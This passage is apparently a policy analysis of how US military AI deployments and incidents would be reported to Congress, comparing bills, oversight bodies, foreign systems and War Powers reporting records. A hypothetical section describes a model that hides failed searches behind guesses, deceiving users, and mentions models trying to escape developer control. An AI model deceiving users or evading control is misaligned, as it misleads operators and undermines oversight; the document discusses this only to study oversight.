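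None of these bills would cover an honest targeting mistake very well. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a separate proposal that comes closer, a programme through which military staff and contractors could report AI systems that cause unintended harm or operate outside approved guardrails. The people who saw the mistake could then report it, which makes more sense than expecting the developer to find out.

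### How long Congress could wait

The table adds the developer's deadline to the government's. It assumes that everyone takes all the time allowed.

| Bill | Developer reports to | Longest wait before Congress hears | Would it reveal a deployment that works normally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill, contractor clause | Defense Department | 10 days for theft, foreign attempts and tampering; 14 for vulnerabilities and behaviour | No |
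| S. 5601 | Defense Department | 10 days for acute risks; 14 for other problems, if Congress must hear of them at all | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | 9 days if harm is imminent or continuing; otherwise 37, or no limit on a literal reading | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | About a year, and longer if the review of an incident runs into the next reporting period | Possibly, but only to Commerce |

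The longest fixed limit is thus 37 days, though reporting under the FRONTIER Act could take far longer. Every period starts when the developer discovers the problem. If thieves copied a model's weights in January and the developer noticed in June, the five months in between would not count toward the limit.

The hypothetical command installed a new version of Company Y's model on July 6, and its target-listing assistant runs on that version. Suppose that on July 10 Company Y learns from its commercial customers that the new version sometimes fails to report a failed search and substitutes a guess. Under Gillibrand's clause, the department would hear by July 17 and the armed services committees by July 24. At 80 entries a day, the assistant would have produced about 1,440 entries with the faulty version by July 24. Under Moran's bill, if Commerce saw no imminent harm, the congressional leaders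 might not hear until August 16, after about 3,280 entries.

The department could stop using the assistant before Congress heard anything, and Gillibrand's clause would give it the information to do so within a week. Moran's bill lets Commerce share reports with other agencies but does not require Commerce to share them. The FRONTIER Act would probably not require a report, because the model had deceived users rather than tried to escape its developer's control.

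Even the fastest report would not mention that the model helps to choose targets, because Company Y does not know this. The company would describe a fault in a general-purpose product. Only a committee that already had a deployment notice from April or May would know to call the command that day.

### The clause that could reveal a deployment

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, even if nothing has gone wrong. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses, general restrictions and assessments of catastrophic risk. If the deployment is confidential for national security reasons, the developer may delay publication but must send the report to the under secretary of commerce by the time the deployment begins.

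An official outside the Defense Department would therefore learn that a new model had gone into secret use, even if it was working as intended. No other developer duty in these bills would do that. But the under secretary works for the same president as the defense secretary, and the bill does not require these reports to go to Congress.

The provision would also miss many deployments. If a developer had already released a model to the public, putting the same model on a classified network might not count as deploying a new one. A special government version is more likely to count, but only if the change is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The report need not identify the military command or mission. It could accurately list "analysis of documents" as the intended use of a model that officers later used to pick targets.

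### Should developers report to Congress directly?

The best argument for having companies report directly to Congress is that their reports would not have to go through the officials whose conduct Congress is checking. Gillibrand's clause sends company reports first to the office of Emil Michael, who led the department's negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the risk analysis behind the company's designation. The department then has a week to write its own summary for the committees. If companies had to send the original report to the committees when they sent it to Michael's office, the longest wait under the clause would fall from 14 days to seven, and officials could not soften the wording.

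Secrecy law is the most immediate obstacle. A company that passes classified information to someone without authority to receive it may be committing a crime, and it cannot decide for itself that a senator's aide has that authority. The incident clause in Gillibrand's bill leaves these restrictions in place. Congress could deal with most of the problem by naming the committee staff who may receive reports and providing a secure way to deliver them.

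Existing whistleblower laws help only a little. They protect many employees of defence contractors from retaliation if they tell Congress about lawbreaking or serious mismanagement, but do not give them a right to reveal classified information. Employees of intelligence contractors have a separate route to the intelligence committees, through an inspector general. Both routes are for people who think something is wrong, so they do not cover an engineer who knows only that a model is running normally.

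Commercial interest could lead a developer to withhold a report when it wants to renew a $200 million contract, or to exaggerate a problem after losing a contract. Moran's bill would partly address this by allowing penalties of up to $2 million for each day a developer failed to report, and by barring courts and regulators from using its report against it. But the bill would not stop the Pentagon from giving the next contract to a supplier it expects to report less. A law on direct reporting should state that a required report does not breach the contract and that officials may not treat it as evidence of a supply-chain risk.

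The principle that private companies should not police an elected government is a strong argument against letting them veto operations, but a much weaker one against having them report to a committee. Voters did not choose Amodei or Elon Musk, and few people would want either of them to decide which lawful operations go ahead. With a report, the operation continues and elected legislators decide what to do about it. But a duty to report "unethical" use, as the senators' letters suggest, would require executives to judge the government's conduct from fragments of information, which they are poorly placed to do.

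A narrower duty would avoid most of these difficulties. A developer could tell the committees about each model it supplied for national security work, directly or through a contractor. It would give the model's name and version, the delivery date, the customer as far as it knew, the known flaws, and any usual limits it had removed. It would not have to say whether the use was wise or lawful. The committees could compare these records with the department's notices and ask about any model that appeared in one set but not the other.

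In the hypothetical case, Company Y would have reported that it had removed the model's usual refusal to suggest targets. If the command had told Congress only that its analysts were using the model to write summaries, committee staff would have had good reason to ask why the command needed that change. The report would be weaker evidence if Company Y had removed the same limit from every government version to satisfy an "any lawful use" contract, because staff could then infer nothing about this command in particular from the change.

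## Who receives the notice and whether it changes decisions

In the hypothetical case, Congress receives a notice on April 20 that, in tests, a command's new targeting assistant listed 6 of 40 medical sites as possible targets. Officers plan to start using the assistant on May 5. Whether anything changes in those 15 days depends mostly on who reads the notice.

### Full committees

The armed services committees can call officials to a private briefing within days and subpoena anyone who refuses. They also write the annual defence bill, so they have more power than any other recipient to punish a department that ignores them. But both chambers must pass any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each. Just Security argues that this inverts the Constitution in matters of war, because Congress now needs a supermajority to stop a war that a president has started, when a majority should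 have to approve it in the first place. A separate bill to ban the assistant would face the same obstacle.

Withholding money is easier, because Congress can put the condition in a bill that the president wants to sign. In its report on the fiscal 2017 intelligence bill, the House intelligence committee complained of late and uneven notices and held back $20 million until the Pentagon certified that it was following the notification rules, according to The Cipher Brief's *Forewarned is Forearmed*. The committee was threatening about 0.1% of the $16.8 billion that the Pentagon had requested for military intelligence that year. The next year's defence act imposed a much larger penalty, but on an agency that did not owe Congress the policy it wanted. The act withheld 40% of the funds of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computer network, until the president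 sent Congress a policy on cyber warfare, as Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues recount in *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare*.

Senators can also hold up nominations. In 2013 the Obama administration was refusing to give the House Judiciary Committee its legal memos on killing the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen, in a drone strike. In March Senator Rand Paul spoke for 13 hours to delay John Brennan's confirmation as CIA director, and by late April the Senate Judiciary Committee had the memos (Ravert 2026, *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*). The timing suggests that pressure helped but doesn't prove it.

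Publishing a secret notice is harder. The intelligence committees can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. The armed services committees, which would receive the notice about the assistant, have no equivalent procedure. The courts are little help either. A committee can refer a suspected crime to the Justice Department, but the attorney general works for the president. When members sue over a use of force, courts usually dismiss the case without ruling on the merits, as a federal appeals court did in 2000 with a suit over the air war in Kosovo.

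A committee's willingness to use these powers depends heavily on who chairs it, because a chair from the president's party has little reason to embarrass the administration. Democrats will take over the committees in January. In October, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) urged the next Congress to reassert itself over the Pentagon.

Even a determined committee may see only part of what is going on. After militants killed four American soldiers in Niger in 2017, senators accused the military of hiding its mission there. Hathaway and colleagues interviewed current and former officials and reached a less sinister explanation, that the Pentagon had told various committees about various programmes in Niger, each under a different legal authority, and nobody in Congress could combine the information. A former staff member told the researchers that everything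 "was notified in pieces". Officials may also favour some committees over others. Ravert quotes Daniel Rosenthal, a former White House counterterrorism director, who wrote that the Pentagon may go to great lengths to inform the armed services committees and "completely ignore" requests from the intelligence committees.

The same confusion could arise with frontier models. If the NSA used Company Y's model to summarise intercepts and a military command used those summaries to choose targets, the intelligence committees might hear about the first use and the armed services committees about the second. A fault in the summaries would matter most to the armed services committees, which might not have been told about the NSA's use of the model.

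Deeks's proposed joint committee on AI would see both uses. Hathaway and colleagues are wary of such solutions, arguing that a single committee on cybersecurity would cut cyber operations off from the wider military and foreign policy they serve. A joint AI committee could have the same weakness, since its members might understand the model without understanding the war in which it is used. Hathaway and colleagues would rather have more members sit on several committees, require joint briefings, let members share secrets with colleagues under clear rules, and create a congressional counterpart to the White House's National Security Council. For AI, a joint briefing would be the quickest of these to arrange, because the department could send the same notice to both sets of committees.

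### A few congressional leaders

The president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert action findings to eight congressional leaders. This makes a leak less likely, but it removes most of what makes a committee useful, including its staff.

After a White House briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, could not fully evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The programme continued, and the public first learned of it from the New York Times in December 2005.

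A senator found it hard to judge surveillance software alone. The notice about the assistant would be harder to judge, because readers would have to multiply the error rate by the number of buildings to see how many errors to expect, which is the most worrying part. If a notice contains details that would help an enemy fool the model, it might be reasonable to limit it to a small group of leaders, but each should be able to bring at least one cleared specialist.

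### Inspectors general and an independent board

An inspector general can go to the command and check, which legislators can't easily do. The Pentagon's inspector general has auditors, can subpoena documents, and must report suspected federal crimes to the attorney general. If an inspector general finds an especially serious problem, the head of the department must send the report to Congress within seven days. But the defence secretary can block an inquiry that would involve operational plans or intelligence, and most questions about the assistant would involve both. The secretary must explain any such decision to Congress.

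Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued.

Deeks has suggested an expert board for national security AI, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The existing board is a bipartisan executive branch agency of up to five members, with access to classified information about counterterrorism. In 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar proposal to the White House for independent external monitoring of AI in national security and intelligence work, according to Just Security.

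The existing board has had some influence. In January 2014 its majority concluded that the NSA lacked an adequate legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and that the programme had done little to stop terrorism. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The board was not the only cause, since Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the programme notorious and a federal appeals court had ruled against it.

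Patel supports the idea of an expert board but thinks the privacy board would need a much wider mission and more money to serve as one. It would also need members whom the president could not easily dismiss. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, leaving it without a quorum. Even an AI board whose members were protected from dismissal could probably only investigate, advise and publish. It would be most useful if it gave the committees a technical reading of each month's notices and told them which deserved a hearing.

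Patel also proposes minimum staffing for the agencies' civil liberties offices, with some staff dedicated to AI and a direct line to the congressional committees. The agencies' chief AI officers have to promote AI as well as check it, which makes it harder to rely on them to report problems.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain and Canada give some of this oversight to judges, who can refuse permission. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who issues a warrant for intrusive surveillance generally needs a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, to approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant before it is approved, and the commissioner must decide within three working days. The commissioners can also draw on a Technology Advisory Panel, a source of expertise that most congressional committees lack.

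A warrant governs what an agency may collect or examine and for what purpose, not which software it uses, so an agency could change the model that sorts intercepted messages without needing a new warrant just for that. The act's closest provision to AI is a 2024 amendment that relaxed the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The government wanted the change partly so that agencies could train AI models. A commissioner must approve each category of data, and a minister must report the approved categories to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee every year. From these reports, the committee can learn something about what data may go into a model, but not where agencies are using it.

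The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses, nominated by the prime minister. It can normally examine an operation only if the operation is over and is of significant national interest. Ministers can withhold information, and the prime minister can remove sensitive material from its reports. The committee oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some defence intelligence, so an army headquarters that used AI to pick targets might fall outside its main work. Parliament's Defence Committee covers the armed forces but has no comparable statutory access to secrets.

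Canada divides oversight between two bodies created in 2019. One is the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who reviews a minister's authorisations before the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, can begin certain kinds of collection and cyber defence. The commissioner sees the information the minister had and decides whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. Offensive cyber operations don't need the commissioner's approval, and authorisations can cover whole classes of activity, so a new AI tool might not need a decision from the commissioner.

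Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency reviews activities after they happen. It can examine national security work in any federal department, including the military, and see almost any information except cabinet confidences. Its recommendations are not binding, but if it thinks an activity may have been illegal, it must report this to the minister, who must send a copy to the attorney general. Canada's domestic intelligence service must also notify the agency after it takes measures to disrupt a threat. Like the American duties, this one applies only when there is an operation, so a service that used a model only to sort files would not have to notify the agency under it.

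The EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty to report deployments, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. For the high-risk systems it does cover, the Act will require public authorities to register many of those they use. Entries from police and border agencies go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. A secret register of this kind would suit military AI. Developers must separately notify the Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", so the Commission could know that a powerful model exists without learning that an army has installed it.

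None of these British, Canadian or EU laws specifically requires anyone to notify an oversight body when a security agency deploys an AI model. But the British and Canadian use of an expert or judicial reader who does not depend on winning a vote is worth copying.

| Recipient | Access | Expertise | Independence | Strongest response to bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full congressional committees | What officials send or a subpoena obtains | Few technical staff | Elected, but the chair may share the president's party | Withhold money or change the law, if both chambers agree |
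| Eight congressional leaders | Restricted covert action findings | Usually no staff present | Elected | Object in private |
| Inspector general | Department files, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry | Auditors and investigators | President can dismiss | Report to Congress; refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Proposed US board for AI | Classified files, if the law grants access | Could recruit specialists | Depends on protection from dismissal | Publish findings and advise |
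| UK judicial commissioners | Warrant applications and agency records | Technology Advisory Panel | Senior judges | Refuse a warrant |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Agency information that ministers do not withhold | Small staff | Legislators nominated by the prime minister | Publish a report, with redactions |
| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | The information the minister had | Small legal office | Retired judge | Refuse an authorisation |
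| Canada's review agency | Nearly everything except cabinet confidences | Research and technical staff | Separate from the agencies it reviews | Publish findings; report possible illegality |

### What 105 War Powers reports contain

The best evidence on whether officials obey a duty to notify comes from a database of War Powers reports kept by the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University. Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, analysed all 105 unclassified reports that presidents sent under the 48-hour rule from April 1975 to the end of 2019. She found that presidents after Nixon had largely complied, and that all but two reports cited a legal authority under US law.

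Presidents were much less forthcoming about how long an operation would last, although the law requires an estimate. Eight reports contained none, and 68 contained only some version of the promise that troops would leave when the mission was over. The other 29 were specific, but 24 of those covered operations that had lasted no more than two days. Presidents therefore made a real forecast in only 5 of the 105 reports. Bridgeman accepts that the length of a new operation can be hard to predict, but she notes that the Pentagon generally calculates such estimates and so should know more than Congress is told.

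Presidents also avoid the words that would start the law's 60-day limit on unauthorised fighting. Bridgeman judged that 38 reports described actual or imminent hostilities. Only one of them, a 1975 report on the rescue of the ship Mayaguez from Cambodian forces, cited the clause that starts the limit. Yet 61 of the 105 reports explained the operation's basis in international law, which the statute doesn't require and which doesn't start the limit.

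Events since then fit this pattern. In November 2025, about 60 days after the first US strike on an alleged drug-smuggling boat, the Trump administration declared that the strikes did not count as hostilities. The letter declaring the hostilities with Iran over came on May 1, 2026, exactly 60 days after the first report on them. The shooting had stopped in April, so the letter had some basis in fact. But US forces struck Iran again in June and July, and the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *War Powers Resolution Reporting Project* lists three more reports, dated June 12, June 29 and July 10, each describing a response to a new Iranian attack. Ronald Reagan's administration likewise reported six clashes in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate events. If the database's dates are right, each of the three 2026 reports came three days after the first strikes it described, missing the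 48-hour deadline.

The database has large gaps. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology* says the database excludes fully classified reports, covert action and most operations under the 2001 force authorisation. By July 2025 the database held more than 120 reports, five of which mentioned a classified annex. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* gives a higher total, 168 reports by March 2017, presumably because it also counts the six-monthly updates. A reviewer in Lawfare worried that this kind of public record could become an "endangered species".

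A collection of reports also can't show how many are missing. Bridgeman compared the collection with other lists of military activity and found inconsistencies. The Reagan administration reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but didn't report shooting down Libyan jets in 1981 and 1989. She knew of no 48-hour report on a remote cyber operation.

The database is even less able to show whether the reports changed what presidents did. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, argues that the War Powers Resolution has failed as a meaningful restraint and mainly provides a minimal reporting framework. Just Security takes a more favorable view of the reports, noting that Congress has never successfully used the resolution to force a withdrawal, which arguably makes the duty to report the resolution's most useful part.

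### Late, vague and missing notices

The worst failures involve officials who did not want Congress to know. In early 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, told the Senate intelligence committee in one sentence of a long briefing that mines had been laid in Nicaragua's harbours, and most members missed it. When they found out about the CIA's role from the press, they were furious. That October, Congress cut off money for the Contra rebels.

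White House officials then found money elsewhere, including from secret arms sales to Iran. In January 1986, Reagan signed a finding for the sales in which he told the CIA not to inform Congress. The law already required notice "in a timely fashion", but the intelligence committees learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine had exposed them. Congress was able to withhold money and hold public hearings, but only after journalists had reported what the White House should have disclosed.

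Later complaints have been more about the quality of notices than about concealment. Task & Purpose's *Congress To Pentagon* quotes a committee report on a defence bill that described recent notices of sensitive military operations as "both untimely and insufficiently detailed". The committee also saw a need to forbid the Pentagon from withholding notices from cleared committee staff, which suggests that the Pentagon had made a practice of withholding some.

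The public record on cyber operations consists mostly of similar complaints. In 2011 members of the Senate Armed Services Committee objected that the Pentagon was leaving cyber activities out of its quarterly reports on clandestine work. Congress responded by requiring quarterly cyber briefings, and in 2017 it added the 48-hour notice. FCW's *House committee pushes for a window into cyberwar* (2019) reports that two years later the House committee complained that the department's threshold for sending these notices was "not aligned with the intent of the committee". The department had been deciding which operations counted as sensitive, and the committee thought it was leaving too many out.

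Congress then added the current risk levels to the definition. Ravert regards this as a retreat that removed much cyber activity from oversight. He overstates the loss, since the quarterly briefings should still cover low-risk operations. But the department assigns the risk levels, so the original problem largely remained.

Nobody appears to have published a count of cyber notices, or of operations that should have produced one and didn't. When FCW wrote its article, only two operations under the more permissive 2018 cyber policy had become public. Committee complaints are useful evidence that notices were late, lacking detail or missing, but a committee can complain only about failures it discovers. It may also be silent because it is satisfied or isn't paying attention.

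### Careful decisions or political cover

Supporters of notification argue that it has much of its effect before anyone in Congress reads the notice, because an official who must describe a tool to a hostile senator has a reason to ask whether it works. Patel adds that an agency's internal overseers, such as its privacy officers, would almost certainly have to help draft a detailed disclosure, and would gain influence by doing so. Ravert makes a similar argument about cyber strategy, where he thinks officials are more likely to reason through their decisions if they have to defend them.

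In the hypothetical case, the notice might change a decision in mid-April, while it is still a draft. The director of operations sees the test results for medical sites in it and, before signing, asks the engineers to make the system automatically remove every building on the protected list. Congress never hears about the version that lacked this check, so no record there would show that the notice had worked.

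That makes the argument hard to test, since researchers cannot easily count bad ideas that officials quietly dropped, but a few cases have surfaced. Newspapers reported in 1983 that the CIA had abandoned a plan to overthrow the ruler of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. In 1975 the CIA told several committees, as the law had recently begun to require, that it was arming factions in Angola's civil war. Congress cut off the money within weeks after the operation leaked. These cases show that notice can help stop an operation, but in Angola publicity probably mattered more.

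Bridgeman warns that her data cannot establish that the duty to report, together with the 60-day limit, deterred presidents from acting alone. Every major war that presidents began between Vietnam and 2019 had some authorisation from Congress, which might reflect deterrence, but presidents may have wanted Congress's support for other reasons. Trump has since begun the Iran campaign without a vote in Congress, which weakens the case for deterrence.

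Sceptics think notice protects officials more than it restrains them. When the NSA's warrantless surveillance became public in 2005, President George W. Bush said congressional leaders had been briefed on it more than a dozen times. Rockefeller's letter was in a safe, and the public saw him as one of the people who had known. A legislator who receives an alarming notice and can do nothing about it shares the blame, and may come to prefer not to be told.

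Legislators may not want to restrain the executive. Ravert counts four congressional hearings on drone strikes between 2008 and 2017, none of which led directly to a law, while the Obama administration carried out roughly 500 strikes. On cyber operations, members of Congress criticised the executive for doing too little. Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* reports that the 2018 defence bill rebuked the Trump administration for "passivity" and authorised action against four countries. Patel cites Deeks's worry that Congress may have little interest in checking military AI, since both parties see the technology as the key to competing with China. A committee notified that only one command had the assistant might respond by asking for wider deployment.

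That would still be accountability of a kind, because elected legislators would be choosing the risk. It would not make the assistant any safer.

Both arguments depend on what officials expect to happen after they send a notice. They will check their work if they expect a competent question and possibly a lost budget line, but if they expect silence, they will produce the paperwork and keep a copy in case of trouble. When Congress reacts to a bad surprise, it often just asks for more reports. After the deaths in Niger, it required an account of US military operations every six months, according to Just Security. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks expects only small steps on AI too, unless a major crisis prompts larger ones.

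### Which findings apply to AI deployments

War Powers reports probably give too encouraging a picture of how well AI notices would work. A president who sends troops abroad has little to gain from hiding it, because journalists and foreign governments will notice. Deploying a new model on a classified network is more like a cyber operation, which outsiders rarely see. The record on cyber notices is therefore the closer comparison, and it is thinner and worse.

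Missing notices would also be harder to spot. If a president failed to report a bombing raid, a committee would eventually ask for the report, but nothing would prompt it to ask about an AI assistant that an analyst had built in an afternoon.

Forecasts in AI notices will probably be about as weak as presidents' estimates of how long a war will last. Officials who would not predict that are unlikely to predict how analysts will use a general-purpose model in six months. They know the model's name, version and test results, so a notice should rely more on those facts than on forecasts.

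Presidents have fought over what counts as "hostilities", which start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. That history suggests officials will resist calling something a high-consequence application under Gillibrand's bill, because the label brings testing, a legal review and a 15-day wait. The department may send every notice it admits to owing and still fight hard over the label, so someone outside the command needs to be able to check it.

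The use of AI is easier to check than the use of troops or spies, because the software can keep a record of it. If the department kept good logs, the inspector general could pick 50 uses of AI in targeting at random each year and check whether each had the required notice. If five had none, the committees could estimate that about 10% of such uses were going unreported, with a range of 3% to 22% because the sample is small. No comparable figure has been published for any of the older notification laws. Staff could report uses missing from the logs through the confidential channels in Schiff's bill. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes these channels as open to people worried about AI misuse, safety or civil liberties.

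For the assistant, the full armed services committees and their cleared staff should receive the notice, and the inspector general should receive a copy. Congress couldn't pass a law before May 5, but it might not need to. A staff member who worked out that one or two medical sites could appear on the list each day could call the director of operations and ask for a filter. The director might well agree, to avoid having to explain at a hearing why the command had not added one, and the inspector general could later check whether the filter worked.
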